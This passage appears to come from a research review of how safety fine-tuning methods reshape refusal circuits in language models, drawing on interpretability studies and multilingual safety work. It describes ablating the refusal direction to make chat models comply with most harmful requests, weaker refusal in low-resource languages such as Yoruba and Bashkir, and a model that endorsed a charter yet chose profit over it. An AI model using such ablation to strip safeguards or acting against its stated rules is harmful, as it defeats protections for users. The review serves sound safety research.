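The outputs of the model trained with reinforcement learning had moved further from the original's, as measured by KL divergence, even though its circuit had changed less. The training used no KL penalty, so a penalty cannot explain why the circuit was better preserved. Shenfeld and colleagues had earlier attributed reinforcement learning's lower rate of forgetting to its outputs staying close to the original model's, and this experiment is a counterexample.

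These overlaps are less impressive when compared with chance. The SFT circuit had about 265 heads, 46% of the network, so a random set of that size would include about 46% of the original circuit. The circuit after reinforcement learning had about 296 heads, which raises the overlap expected by chance to 51%. The SFT circuit's overlap was therefore only about 6 percentage points above chance, while the reinforcement learning circuit's was about 17 points above. The methods still differ, but about a third of the raw gap comes from the difference in circuit size.

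The design also limits the conclusion, because reinforcement learning started from the SFT model. The experiment therefore compares SFT alone with SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and the extra stage seems to have brought some of the original heads back into use. The study covers one small model and one subject and leaves out the feed-forward layers, so it doesn't show which method would preserve more of a model's circuitry in safety training.

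### Three safety methods on the same base models

Nguyen and colleagues, whose 20,000 examples are our recurring safety case, designed their study to isolate the effect of the training method. They trained copies of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen base models in three ways:

- SFT on prompts and responses;
- reasoning-augmented SFT, in which the training text also includes written reasoning about whether the request is safe;
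- ORPO, with a safe response preferred to an unsafe one.

The data come from *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026), which argues that models are vulnerable to disguised requests because their refusals lack deep reasoning. The dataset therefore has a version with reasoning.

Both kinds of SFT used the full mix of general and safety prompts. ORPO needs pairs of responses, so Nguyen and colleagues matched the safety prompts to the original BeaverTails dataset and trained on the resulting 11,179 preference examples. At the same batch size and number of passes, ORPO took about 260 steps, compared with 470 for SFT, and used none of the general prompts. Any difference between ORPO and the other methods could therefore come from the data as well as the objective. The two kinds of SFT are easier to compare because they used the same prompts, though the reasoning in one of them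 adds a good deal of text.

#### Differences in the refusal direction

A refusal direction is a direction in a model's internal activations that separates requests the model refuses from those it answers. Nguyen and colleagues estimated one at each layer from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, by subtracting the average activation on the harmless prompts from the average on the harmful ones. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.

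In all three architectures, each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those the other two methods produced. The SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning-augmented SFT. In the later layers of Gemma, the similarity between SFT and ORPO fell from 0.8 to 0.72. Resampling the prompts for a single Gemma model kept the similarity above 0.9, so the choice of prompts does not explain the difference between SFT and ORPO.

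The methods also differed in where the direction was strongest relative to the size of the activations. With SFT and ORPO, it peaked in the middle-to-late layers of Llama and Qwen, roughly layers 22 to 30. In Gemma, the ORPO direction was instead strongest in the late layers. With reasoning-augmented SFT, the direction's relative strength rose gradually through the network without a sharp peak. The three methods' directions partly converged again in Gemma's middle layers. In Qwen only the SFT and ORPO directions did so, and the convergence was weakest in Llama.

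Timing may explain some of the contrast with reasoning-augmented SFT. After this training, Gemma and Qwen write out their reasoning before they answer. The decision to refuse can therefore come later, which makes it less necessary to represent "refuse" as soon as the model has read the prompt. A different direction at the end of the prompt does not necessarily mean a different mechanism at the moment of refusal.

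#### Differences in the components that cause refusal

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components responsible by replacing activations on a harmful prompt with those from a harmless one and measuring how far the model moved from refusing to complying. A score of 1 means the replacement accounts for the whole shift. Scores are positive for components that promote refusal and negative for those that suppress it. They tested whole layers first, then the attention heads and feed-forward layers within the five layers that had the largest effects.

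| Base model | SFT | Reasoning-augmented SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | One attention head in layer 30 suppresses refusal (−0.33) | Feed-forward layer 31 promotes refusal strongly (+0.90) | Effects spread over several feed-forward layers |
| Gemma 2 9B | All tested components promote refusal to a similar degree | Uneven: feed-forward layer 39 suppresses (−0.44), layer 37 promotes (+0.25) | All tested components promote refusal to a similar degree |
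| Qwen3 8B | Late feed-forward layers promote refusal | Feed-forward layer 31 suppresses refusal (−0.36) | Feed-forward layer 32 promotes refusal (+0.48); the strongest head adds less (+0.19) |

In Llama, the head that suppressed refusal after SFT suppressed it less after reasoning-augmented SFT (−0.20) and even less after ORPO (−0.15). The training method also changed which component mattered most.

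Nguyen and colleagues conclude that reasoning-augmented SFT produces a distinct kind of circuit, uneven and dominated by feed-forward layers, in every architecture. This is broadly true, but the details vary. The strongest component promotes refusal in Llama and suppresses it in the other two models, and Qwen's circuits were dominated by feed-forward layers whatever the training method. Some of the component rankings are also unstable. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the rankings in Gemma had an average correlation with the original of 0.93 for reasoning-augmented SFT, but only 0.45 for SFT and 0.39 for ORPO. We would expect such low correlations if many components had nearly equal effects. In Qwen the correlations were between 0.79 and 0.90 for all three methods.

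The architecture also affected how refusal was connected to other abilities. Adding the refusal direction to Llama's activations at a strength of 10 reduced its accuracy on general knowledge questions from 35.5% to zero after SFT, and from 31.5% to 4.0% after reasoning-augmented SFT. In Gemma, accuracy after SFT stayed between 52% and 56% at strengths up to 20. Qwen was in between. Nguyen and colleagues take this to mean that refusal overlaps with general knowledge in Llama but is separate from it in Gemma. However, the same strength may not disturb both models equally.

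Similar amounts of training on the same base model led to different refusal circuits. This matters for the inference from language adaptation because it means that data volume alone cannot have determined the outcome. The researchers traced causal components only after fine-tuning, so we can't tell from the study which of these circuits came from the base model. They found that even the first layer had some effect on refusal in every case except Gemma's reasoning-augmented version, and they suggest that the model had learned concepts of harm in pretraining. But replacing activations that early mostly replaces information about the words in the prompt, so the first-layer effect is weak evidence of an inherited concept.

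The experiments cover one model size per architecture, all between 8 and 9 billion parameters, and include no reinforcement learning. Nguyen and colleagues fixed the random seed, so we don't know how much two runs of the same method would differ. The measurements are also noisy. When they ran the same Gemma ORPO model twice under matched conditions, 18 of the 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance. The most reliable finding is the difference between reasoning-augmented SFT and the other methods, since it appeared in three architectures.

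### How far into the response training reaches

The objective also affects how far into a response safety training changes the model, the sense of "shallow" that Qi and colleagues introduced. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives this for training that minimises expected harm under a KL penalty. The harm term's gradient at position t is the average, over possible openings, of

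Cov( h_t , ∇ log π(y_t | y_<t) )

where h_t is the expected harm of the finished response given its first t tokens. Suppose the first ten tokens settle whether a response is harmful. Then h_t is the same whatever the eleventh token is, the covariance is zero, and the harm term has no effect at that position. The KL penalty keeps the model's later predictions where they were.

On this account, more examples or longer training would not deepen the effect, because the objective provides no signal at later positions. This assumes that the opening of a response fully determines whether it is harmful. If a model sometimes starts to comply and then stops, later tokens still affect the expected harm, and the gradient there is small but not zero.

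Young proposes adding a penalty for failing to recover. During training, the model receives the opening of a harmful response and is penalised if its next token does not begin a refusal. The optimum has the same form as before, with the log-odds of recovery increasing by a fixed amount at each position. If the base model would recover 1% of the time, an increase of 4 in the log-odds raises that to about 36%. The derivation helps explain why Qi and colleagues' recovery examples were effective.

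Changing the order of the training examples can also deepen the effect. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that presents preference pairs from easy to hard. They started with versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B from which others had removed the safety training. A pair counted as easy if the model's own answer was more similar to the safe response than to the unsafe one. They split the pairs into three stages, introduced harder ones gradually within each stage, and replaced the reference model with the current model between stages.

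They then measured how much training had suppressed each token of an unsafe response:

δ(t) = log π_before(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_after(y_t | x, y_<t)

Suppression at positions 20 to 100 rose from 3.3 with standard DPO to 9.0 with the staged version, averaged over 200 unsafe responses per model and then across the three models. If these are natural logarithms, a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely with standard DPO and about 8,000 times less likely with the staged version. Total suppression roughly tripled. When forced to begin with the opening of a harmful answer, Qwen3 also gave harmful responses less often, 23.5% of the time compared with 60.0% with standard DPO.

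Both versions used the same preference pairs and LoRA settings, and the staged version took no more training steps, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. The changing reference model may explain part of it. In the idealised formula for KL-penalised training, each stage reweights the distribution produced by the previous one. Three stages with a reward gap of 4β each would therefore have the same effect as a single gap of 12β, enough to raise a one-in-a-million behaviour to about 14%. Kumar and colleagues measured suppression only for standard DPO and the complete method, so we can't separate the effect of the new references from that of the easy-to-hard order.

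### What carries over to each safety method

Safety mid-training has the most in common with language adaptation, because it uses the same next-token objective on running text. The Basque experiments make it reasonable to expect that a model's old abilities may suffer unless mid-training includes some of the original kind of text or otherwise limits early changes to the weights. The experiments can't be used to predict whether documents about safety will lead a model to refuse.

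SFT has the same loss formula but a narrower set of prompts and responses. Here too, results from language adaptation are useful evidence that training on unfamiliar examples risks forgetting. They are a poor guide to the refusal circuit, though, because in experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, adding written reasoning to otherwise similar SFT data changed which components mattered.

DPO and ORPO train on rejected responses, which have no counterpart in language adaptation, so language adaptation can't show what a model does internally to make a particular answer less likely. The reweighting argument does not cover ORPO, because ORPO lacks the reference model that DPO uses to limit how far outputs should move.

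Reinforcement learning trains on responses the model already produces, so it should disturb existing circuits less than training on unfamiliar Basque text does. If a language study showed that circuits survived billions of tokens of Basque, we could reasonably expect many of them to survive reinforcement learning for safety. But their survival would not show that the model uses them to refuse requests.

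## Checking whether the target behaviour is new to the model

A model can reuse a circuit only if it already has one that helps with the new task, so how new the task is could matter more than the amount of training data. To test this, researchers have to vary how familiar the task is and keep the rest of the training the same. That is hard with models trained on web text, because nobody knows exactly what they learned, so the clearest experiments use small models and artificial tasks.

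### Counting letters with an old skill or a new one

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pretrained small transformers on several tasks, including counting how often the letter a, b or c occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned the models to count only b. During pretraining, b had been the letter to count in 0.1%, 10% or 30% of the counting examples, depending on the model, so the fine-tuning task was almost new to some models and familiar to others.

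They also built a shortcut into the fine-tuning data. In a chosen share of the strings, there was exactly one more b than a, so a model that could count a's only had to add 1 to get the number of b's. If f(x) is the number of a's in a string x, and g(n) = n + 1, the shortcut computes g(f(x)). It gives the correct answer, 3, for "ababb", but it gives 2 for "abbbb", which has four b's.

Jain and colleagues call a model's existing capability f strongly relevant to a new task if fine-tuning can add a wrapper g so that g(f(x)) is correct for every input the task covers. The capability is weakly relevant if g(f(x)) is correct on the fine-tuning examples but not on the task as a whole. For example, counting a's is weakly relevant to counting b's.

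Models that had often counted b in pretraining learned the task properly, as long as the shortcut failed on some of the fine-tuning strings. Models that had rarely counted b mostly learned the shortcut and did badly on strings where it failed.

The researchers then tested whether the models that had learned the shortcut still had their old ability to count a's. In models fine-tuned with a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons brought the ability back and made the models worse at the new task. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, could usually still predict the number of a's.

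They also used reverse fine-tuning, which means retraining a model on its original task. Models that had been familiar with b relearned to count a in 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had learned the shortcut needed about 3,000. A control model that had learned to count b in pretraining, and was then trained to count a, needed about 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. The models with the shortcut therefore recovered the wrapped ability in only about a third fewer steps than the control needed to learn it.

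The old computation did not always survive. Raising the learning rate from a hundredth to a tenth of the pretraining average made the probe worse at recovering the number of a's in models that had rarely counted b. In another experiment, Jain and colleagues compiled a program for counting a directly into a transformer's weights, which made its attention patterns easy to read. After most fine-tuning runs, the model still attended to a. The pattern changed, reflecting new computation, only when the learning rate was high and the fine-tuning data contained no shortcut that made counting a useful.

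A test with more realistic text supports the idea that old abilities survive fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues trained models to write short children's stories with features such as a plot twist, then fine-tuned them to avoid twists. Several of these models still wrote twists fairly often, which gave them a head start in relearning. The fairest comparison therefore uses a fine-tuned model that wrote twists in only 12% of its stories, the same rate as a control model whose pretraining data had none. After 30 steps of training on twists, the fine-tuned model wrote them in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 300 steps, the rates were 69% and 44%. By 3,000 steps, the control had caught up.

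### Arithmetic that the base model did badly

Some of the best-known evidence for reuse comes from tasks the model could already do. GPT-2, for example, gets about 98% on the name task before fine-tuning. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose tasks with more room for improvement. Before fine-tuning, Pythia-1.4B solved 18.3% of additions and subtractions with numbers up to 300 and continued 15.7% of number sequences correctly. Training all its weights raised these scores to 79.2% and 91.5%.

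They used EAP-IG to extract a circuit at each of a series of checkpoints and measured how much it changed from one to the next:

Δ = (1/n) · Σ_t (s_t→t+1 / S₀) × 100%

Here s_t→t+1 is the number of nodes (components) or edges (connections) that entered or left the circuit between two checkpoints, n is the number of such intervals, and S₀ is the number in the initial circuit. Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Most of the edge changes were in the middle layers, and the first layers changed little. The researchers found the same contrast between edges and nodes with LoRA, with full fine-tuning, and in two larger models. They conclude that fine-tuning formed new circuits.

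The contrast comes partly from the counting method. A component stays in the circuit as long as one of its connections does. If an attention head has ten connections and training replaces nine, that counts as 18 edge changes (nine removed and nine added) and no node change. High node similarity is therefore weak evidence that the components kept their old functions. The initial circuits also belong to models that usually gave wrong answers, and a circuit can reproduce such a model's outputs faithfully without being able to do arithmetic.

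The edge changes seem to carry some information about the task. When Wang and colleagues gave extra LoRA capacity to the five layers where the edges had changed most, the model continued 92.2% of the sequences correctly, compared with 81.7% when they gave it to five random layers. On multiplication and division, though, the two choices differed by only half a percentage point.

A low score before fine-tuning doesn't show that every part of a task is new to the model, because the model can learn the task by reusing parts it already has. Pythia solved 0.9% of two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45 before fine-tuning and about 60% after it. Of the 100 most important connections for these problems, 69 were also in the top 100 of a circuit made by merging the circuits for the two separate steps. For comparison, the circuits for the separate steps had 51 in common with each other.

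### Refusal before safety training

Base models already refuse some harmful requests. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average, the base models refused 48% of them, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Base and chat models each refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

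Some of this may be an early form of safety training. Qwen and Gemma were trained after ChatGPT's release, so their pretraining text may include chatbot refusals. Lawrence Chan commented on the post that Gemma 2's developers filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data, and that Qwen2's data included instructions and text written by earlier Qwen models.

LLaMA 1 is a useful comparison because its web text predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but often bluntly or by claiming not to understand. In a later test, Pythia 12B, also trained on older text, refused 13%. With a prompt introducing a polite and helpful assistant, it refused all of them, though many of these refusals also amounted to claims of incompetence. Refusal rates in base models therefore depend heavily on the prompt. Models can learn to decline without chatbot text, but such text probably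 makes declining more familiar to them.

### Searching for a refusal circuit in base models

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, looked for the components behind these early refusals. They worked with the neurons in the feed-forward layers, which they define as the rows of the weight matrices, and gave each neuron a mask that could switch it on or off. With the model's weights frozen, they adjusted the masks to minimise

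L = L_refuse(selected neurons) + L_comply(all other neurons) + 0.05 · (size of the selection)

The first term is the loss on written refusals when the model can use only the selected neurons. The second is the loss on harmful answers when the model can use only the other neurons. The search used 100 harmful prompts and stopped after 50 updates.

The base models refused 16% to 48% of harmful requests from a different dataset. They refused 100% when only the selected neurons, under 1% of the candidates, were switched on, and none when only the remaining neurons were. Yu and colleagues conclude that base models contain weak but complete refusal circuits.

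Yu and colleagues' search may not have found a circuit the model was already using. It made roughly a million on-or-off choices in Llama 3 8B to produce refusals, so it was itself a form of training and may have assembled a refusal mechanism from neurons that normally do other things. The isolated circuit also refused about twice as often as the whole model. The experiment doesn't show whether this is because the search built a new mechanism or because the other neurons normally suppress an existing one. All the attention layers stayed switched on, so the circuit is also larger than it sounds.

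One test is to give the isolated circuit harmless requests, which Yu and colleagues do not report doing. If it answers "I cannot" to everything, it cannot recognise harm, and 100% refusal on harmful prompts would be easy to achieve. The search used only harmful prompts, so it did not penalise indiscriminate refusal. Yu and colleagues could also run the same search for a behaviour the base model never shows. If that search also succeeded, finding a circuit would not be evidence that the model had been using it.

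Removing the selected neurons from an otherwise intact model gives better evidence:

| Model | Refused harmful requests: intact | Without the circuit | Without random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 55.4% | 0.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.0% | 0.6% | 22.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 35.9% | 0.6% | 42.1% |

The selected neurons matter to refusal, but the search also optimised the remaining neurons to comply, which was not done for the random controls. In Qwen, removing random neurons accounted for more than half of the drop. The Mistral model in this test was instruction-tuned, so only two of the three results concern base models.

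Yu and colleagues then tracked the circuit during safety SFT of Llama 3 8B, starting each search from the circuit found at the previous checkpoint. The overlap between circuits at neighbouring checkpoints fell from 98% initially to 78% after 20 checkpoints, and the overlap with the base model's circuit fell to about 60%. Yet independent searches at the same checkpoint gave circuits with an overlap of only 26%. If these circuits are about the same size, any two share roughly 41% of their neurons. This is far more than chance, but it means many different sets of neurons can produce refusals.

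It also makes the apparent drift hard to interpret without a baseline of repeated searches on an unchanged model from the same starting circuit. The searches during training agreed more closely because each started from the previous search's result.

### Training only the old circuit

Yu and colleagues also tested whether these neurons were enough for safety training. They restricted LoRA to the neurons in the circuit from the untuned model. They compared this with ordinary LoRA, which could change all the attention and feed-forward matrices, and with LoRA restricted to the same number of random neurons. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench, a safety benchmark. The second is the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model refused. Lower is better for both.

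| Model and training | Ordinary LoRA | Random neurons | Refusal circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, SFT | 17.0% / 18.8% | 18.9% / 2.8% | 5.7% / 1.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 17.0% / 2.8% | 6.9% / 3.6% | 0.6% / 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SFT | 0.6% / 28.4% | 20.8% / 5.6% | 6.9% / 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, DPO | 0.0% / 34.8% | 0.0% / 8.0% | 0.0% / 17.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, SFT | 0.6% / 7.6% | 9.4% / 5.2% | 2.5% / 5.6% |
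| Mistral 7B Instruct, DPO | 16.4% / 4.8% | 37.7% / 2.0% | 7.6% / 5.6% |

Averaged over the models and methods, restricted training produced safer models with fewer unnecessary refusals than ordinary LoRA. But on HarmBench, it did better in three cases, worse in two and equally well in one. Training randomly chosen neurons often avoided unnecessary refusals just as well or better, so much of that benefit seems to come from changing fewer weights. After SFT, all three circuit-trained models complied with harmful requests phrased to look harmless more often than the ordinary LoRA models did.

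The advantage over random neurons on HarmBench is more convincing. Across four runs of SFT per model, harmful requests succeeded 5% to 11% of the time with the circuit and 13% to 20% with random neurons, so the choice of neurons mattered. However, the search for the circuit used the same dataset of harmful prompts and refusals as the SFT, so it may have picked neurons well suited to producing that text, whether or not the base model used them to refuse.

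If the circuit is genuine, the experiment shows that improving old components can be enough to teach a model to refuse. It does not show that ordinary safety training works this way. Ordinary training could change the same neurons, but it also changed weights elsewhere, and in some models its results were worse. If it had only reused the old circuit, restricting it to that circuit should have made little difference. The restricted training is also not rerouting in the strict sense, because it changed the weights of the selected neurons and therefore what they compute.

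### Safety behaviour has several parts

Safe behaviour depends on several abilities, and some may be newer to a base model than others, so asking whether the model can refuse is too broad. Using a new language also depends on abilities that differ in this way. Llama 2 7B was trained on almost no Basque but already had many of the concepts that Basque words express. The table pairs parts of safety behaviour with the parts of a language they most resemble.

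| Part of safety behaviour | Nearest part of a new language | Reason for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising harm | Meaning | The concepts do not belong to one policy or one language |
| Declining | Syntax | The model may already know the general pattern |
| Applying a particular policy's boundaries | Morphology and vocabulary | Many details are conventions that general knowledge cannot supply |
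| Reasoning from written rules | None | The model has to apply a stated rule to a case |
| Honesty about its own actions | None | The model has to represent and report what it did |

#### Recognising harm

Base models already seem to have much of what safety fine-tuning targets. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B from pretraining through post-training. A linear probe could recognise moral content in the model's activations at every checkpoint. The study also identified a small set of directions that separate moral from neutral text. These were already close to their final form after 1,000 steps of pretraining. SFT rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later post-training left them almost unchanged.

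But a model can have this knowledge without using it to refuse. In a causal test on 42 matched pairs of requests, Reblitz-Richardson swapped increasingly large parts of the moral representation between the two requests. The effect on the model's moral judgements kept growing, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after a single direction, which represented harm. About three-quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral representation. The result may not hold for other models, since Llama 3.1 8B seemed to use broader moral content to refuse in a less thorough test.

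#### Declining

Base models can write refusals, but it is less clear whether safety-trained models refuse through the same mechanism. Kissane and colleagues took the refusal direction from the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B and tested it in the corresponding base models. Adding the direction made the base models refuse more, and removing it almost stopped them from refusing. Kissane and colleagues conclude that chat training strengthened an existing mechanism in these two models. The results for LLaMA 1 suggested larger changes.

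*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion by testing the reverse transfer, from base model to chat model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction reduced this to 1%, while removing the base model's direction only reduced it to 95%. Adding its own direction made it refuse every harmless request, but adding the base model's made it refuse only 8%. Du and colleagues also report limited transfer from base to chat in the Gemma and Qwen models that Kissane and colleagues studied.

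The two results are compatible. Base models respond to the chat model's direction, so the components that turn this signal into a refusal may already exist in the base model. Chat models respond weakly to the base model's direction, so the signal that triggers refusal seems to have changed. Refusal would then be a mixture of reuse and new learning. This pattern isn't universal, though. When Du and colleagues added the base model's direction to a version of Llama 3.1 8B with only SFT, it refused 85% of harmless requests.

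Reblitz-Richardson's measurements also suggest that the signal is mostly new. In OLMo 3, the refusal directions before and after post-training had a cosine similarity of 0.155 (about 81 degrees apart). Matched random directions rarely exceeded 0.07, so a weak precursor existed before post-training. Repeated estimates of each direction agreed closely, so noise doesn't explain the low similarity. The similarity also stayed flat through the last stage of pretraining. However, Reblitz-Richardson measured the chat model's direction at the marker just before the assistant's reply, where a base model probably doesn't store a decision. Some of the difference may therefore reflect where the model represents refusal rather than how it produces a refusal.

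The closest finding about language is that models track names with the same circuit in English and Chinese but need some different components where the grammars differ. The shared circuit is a better analogy for writing a refusal than for deciding when to refuse.

#### Applying a particular policy's boundaries

General knowledge of harm does not determine which requests a developer's policy forbids. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to write persuasive content on topics such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost every request. The models also differ in pretraining, so this comparison does not show which stage of training produced the difference.

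In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for features that appear only after chat training. A crosscoder learns one list of features from the activations of a base model and its chat version, with a separate direction for each feature in each model. If the base model's direction has length zero, the feature counts as chat-only.

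Earlier crosscoders overstated the number of chat-only features, because their training penalised long directions and could shrink a weak but real base-model direction to zero. It could also describe a shared feature separately in each model. To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues measured how well each chat feature explained the activations of each model:

ν = β_base / β_chat

Here β is the amount of scaling that makes a feature best fit a model's activations. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. In Gemma 2 2B, versions of this test for each of the two errors showed that most of the 3,176 supposedly chat-only features were not specific to the chat model. A different training method, which keeps only the most active features, largely avoided the problem.

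Some of the remaining features concerned refusal, and they responded to different kinds of request. One was active on requests for harmful instructions, while another responded to a hostile generalisation about French people but not to a question about building a bomb. These features look more like a set of policy categories than a single concept of harm. Chat-specific features also affected behaviour. Adding the most chat-specific half of the 3,176 leading features to the base model's activations closed 50% of the gap between its predictions and the chat model's early in the response, while adding the least chat-specific half closed 6%.

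But the method cannot distinguish a feature that chat training created from an old feature that is now active on different inputs, so it cannot show whether training built something new or rerouted what was already there. The new categories could be something the model had to learn, like Basque verb endings, or old concepts with a new use.

Unnecessary refusals suggest that models sometimes learn a substitute for the policy. After ordinary LoRA training on refusals, Llama 3 8B refused 18.8% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 0.8%. The model may have relied on an existing ability to notice alarming words, which Jain and colleagues would call weakly relevant. That ability works on the training examples but doesn't reliably separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

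#### Reasoning from written rules

Base models have some of the abilities needed to apply a written safety policy, since Llama 2 7B could infer rules from examples in its prompt before its Basque training. The model must also decide which rule covers a case and answer accordingly. Baines and colleagues found that knowing the rules is not enough, because their model endorsed the charter in conversation but usually chose profit over it.

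Nguyen and colleagues found distinctive refusal components after reasoning-augmented SFT, but they did not trace components in the base models, so it is unclear whether the refusal components include circuits the base models already had for following rules. A direct test would trace how a base model applies a harmless written rule, then check whether the safety-tuned model uses the same components to apply a safety rule.

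#### Honesty about its own actions

The closest evidence concerns the truth of factual statements. Du and colleagues trained probes on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish true statements from false ones, such as claims about which country a city is in. On the Instruct version, these probes were within four percentage points of the accuracy of probes trained on that version. The base model's truthfulness direction also changed the Instruct model's true-or-false answers about as effectively as the Instruct model's own direction did.

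So post-training largely preserved the model's representation of factual truth. But a model can represent facts about cities accurately and still misreport what it did during a task. To report its actions honestly, it also has to identify which were its own and describe them accurately, even when training has rewarded a more favourable account.

Minder and colleagues found one possibly relevant feature, which was active on questions about personal experiences and much more strongly on "When were you scared?" than on "When are people scared?" Chat training therefore seems to have changed how Gemma 2 2B represents questions addressed to the model. The feature doesn't show whether the model's answers are honest. It is also unclear which existing circuit honest reporting could reuse, because a base model has learned to continue accounts of what other people did rather than to report on its own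 actions as an assistant.

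## Using models trained on both a new language and safety

The closest available evidence on both kinds of training comes from multilingual safety research. Each experiment keeps the architecture and base model fixed. Researchers have safety-tuned a multilingual model in one language and tested it in others, added the weight changes from chat training to a language-adapted model, and trained safety-tuned models on new languages to see whether they stay safe.

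### Safety training in English, tested in 17 languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used DPO to make several multilingual models less toxic. They trained on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They then gave the models prompts in 17 languages, sampled 25 short continuations of each, and measured the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. For mGPT, which has 1.3 billion parameters, this share fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For Llama 2 7B, which they trained with a form of LoRA, it fell from 55.5% to 21.4%.

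To explain the transfer, the researchers trained a probe to recognise toxic English comments and looked for feed-forward neurons in mGPT whose outputs pointed in a similar direction to the probe. Of the 100 closest, 36 were active when the model continued toxic English prompts. Some of these neurons promoted related words in several languages, and toxic prompts in many other languages activated the same set. Turning the 36 neurons down by hand reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032, on a scale from 0 to 1. DPO also reduced their activity in every language.

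English training therefore affected other languages through neurons they share, much as English and Chinese share heads for tracking names. The neurons already promoted toxic words before DPO, so the mechanism that training suppressed was old. It is less clear what suppressed it. A neuron's activation is

a = σ(w · x)

where x is the input from earlier layers, w is the neuron's input weights, and σ is a fixed non-linear function. DPO could lower a by changing w, so that the neuron responds differently to the same input, which is not rerouting in the strict sense. It could also change x, either by using existing components differently or by building a new one that keeps the toxic neurons quiet. Li and colleagues measured the activations but did not separate these possibilities.

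Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages with the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. Li and colleagues measured how often a sentence could be matched to its English translation using the model's representations. This accuracy correlated at 0.73 with the reduction in toxicity, so transfer seems to depend on how similarly the model represents a language and English.

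### One refusal direction in many languages

Refusing harmful requests also relies on shared representations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages and estimated refusal directions in several chat models. To remove a direction r of length 1 from an activation x, they subtracted the part of x that lies along it:

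x′ = x − (r · x) r

Removing the English direction at every layer made the models comply with far more harmful requests in all the languages. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction had much the same effect, raising compliance to around 90% or more in languages where the models had usually refused. The directions for different languages were roughly parallel.

These were finished chat models, and their developers may have used safety data in several languages, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of English training the way Li and colleagues' does. It also doesn't show whether the refusal mechanism was already in the base model or was built during post-training. If pretraining gave a model one representation of harmful requests across many languages, a new mechanism that used it would work in all of them. A shared refusal direction therefore need not come from the base model,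 and in OLMo 3, post-training changed the refusal direction greatly.

Yoruba was an exception. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extended the test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, and the table shows its compliance in the other languages.

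| Language | Unmodified model | English direction removed | English direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 43% |

Removing the English direction had little room to raise compliance in Bashkir and Tajik. To allow for this, Ivanova computed the share of the remaining room that each intervention used:

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

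By this measure, removing the English direction eliminated about 81% of the remaining refusals in Bashkir and 89% in Tajik. The few refusals in these languages therefore seem to depend on much the same mechanism as English refusals.

The reverse did not hold. Removing the Bashkir direction raised compliance in English only to 5.9% and lowered it in Bashkir itself to 72.2%. When a model answers about nine in ten harmful requests in a language, there are few refusals from which to estimate a direction. The study covers one model and relies on machine translations, which Ivanova checked using related languages and, for Bashkir, partly through Russian loanwords.

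### Adding a chat update to a language-adapted model

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, combined the two kinds of training by arithmetic. They trained the Llama 2 13B base model on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. They then subtracted the original base model's weights from those of Meta's chat version, and added the difference to the Chinese model:

θ_new = θ_Chinese + (θ_chat − θ_base)

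The term in brackets, the chat vector, contains everything the chat model learned after pretraining, including how to be helpful and safe. Huang and colleagues compared the result with models fine-tuned on about 80,000 Chinese instructions. The table shows how often each model gave unsafe responses, with 200 prompts per category.

| Training | Insults | Crime | Privacy | Average of all seven categories |
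|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese text, then Chinese instructions | 66.0% | 37.5% | 15.5% | 21.4% |
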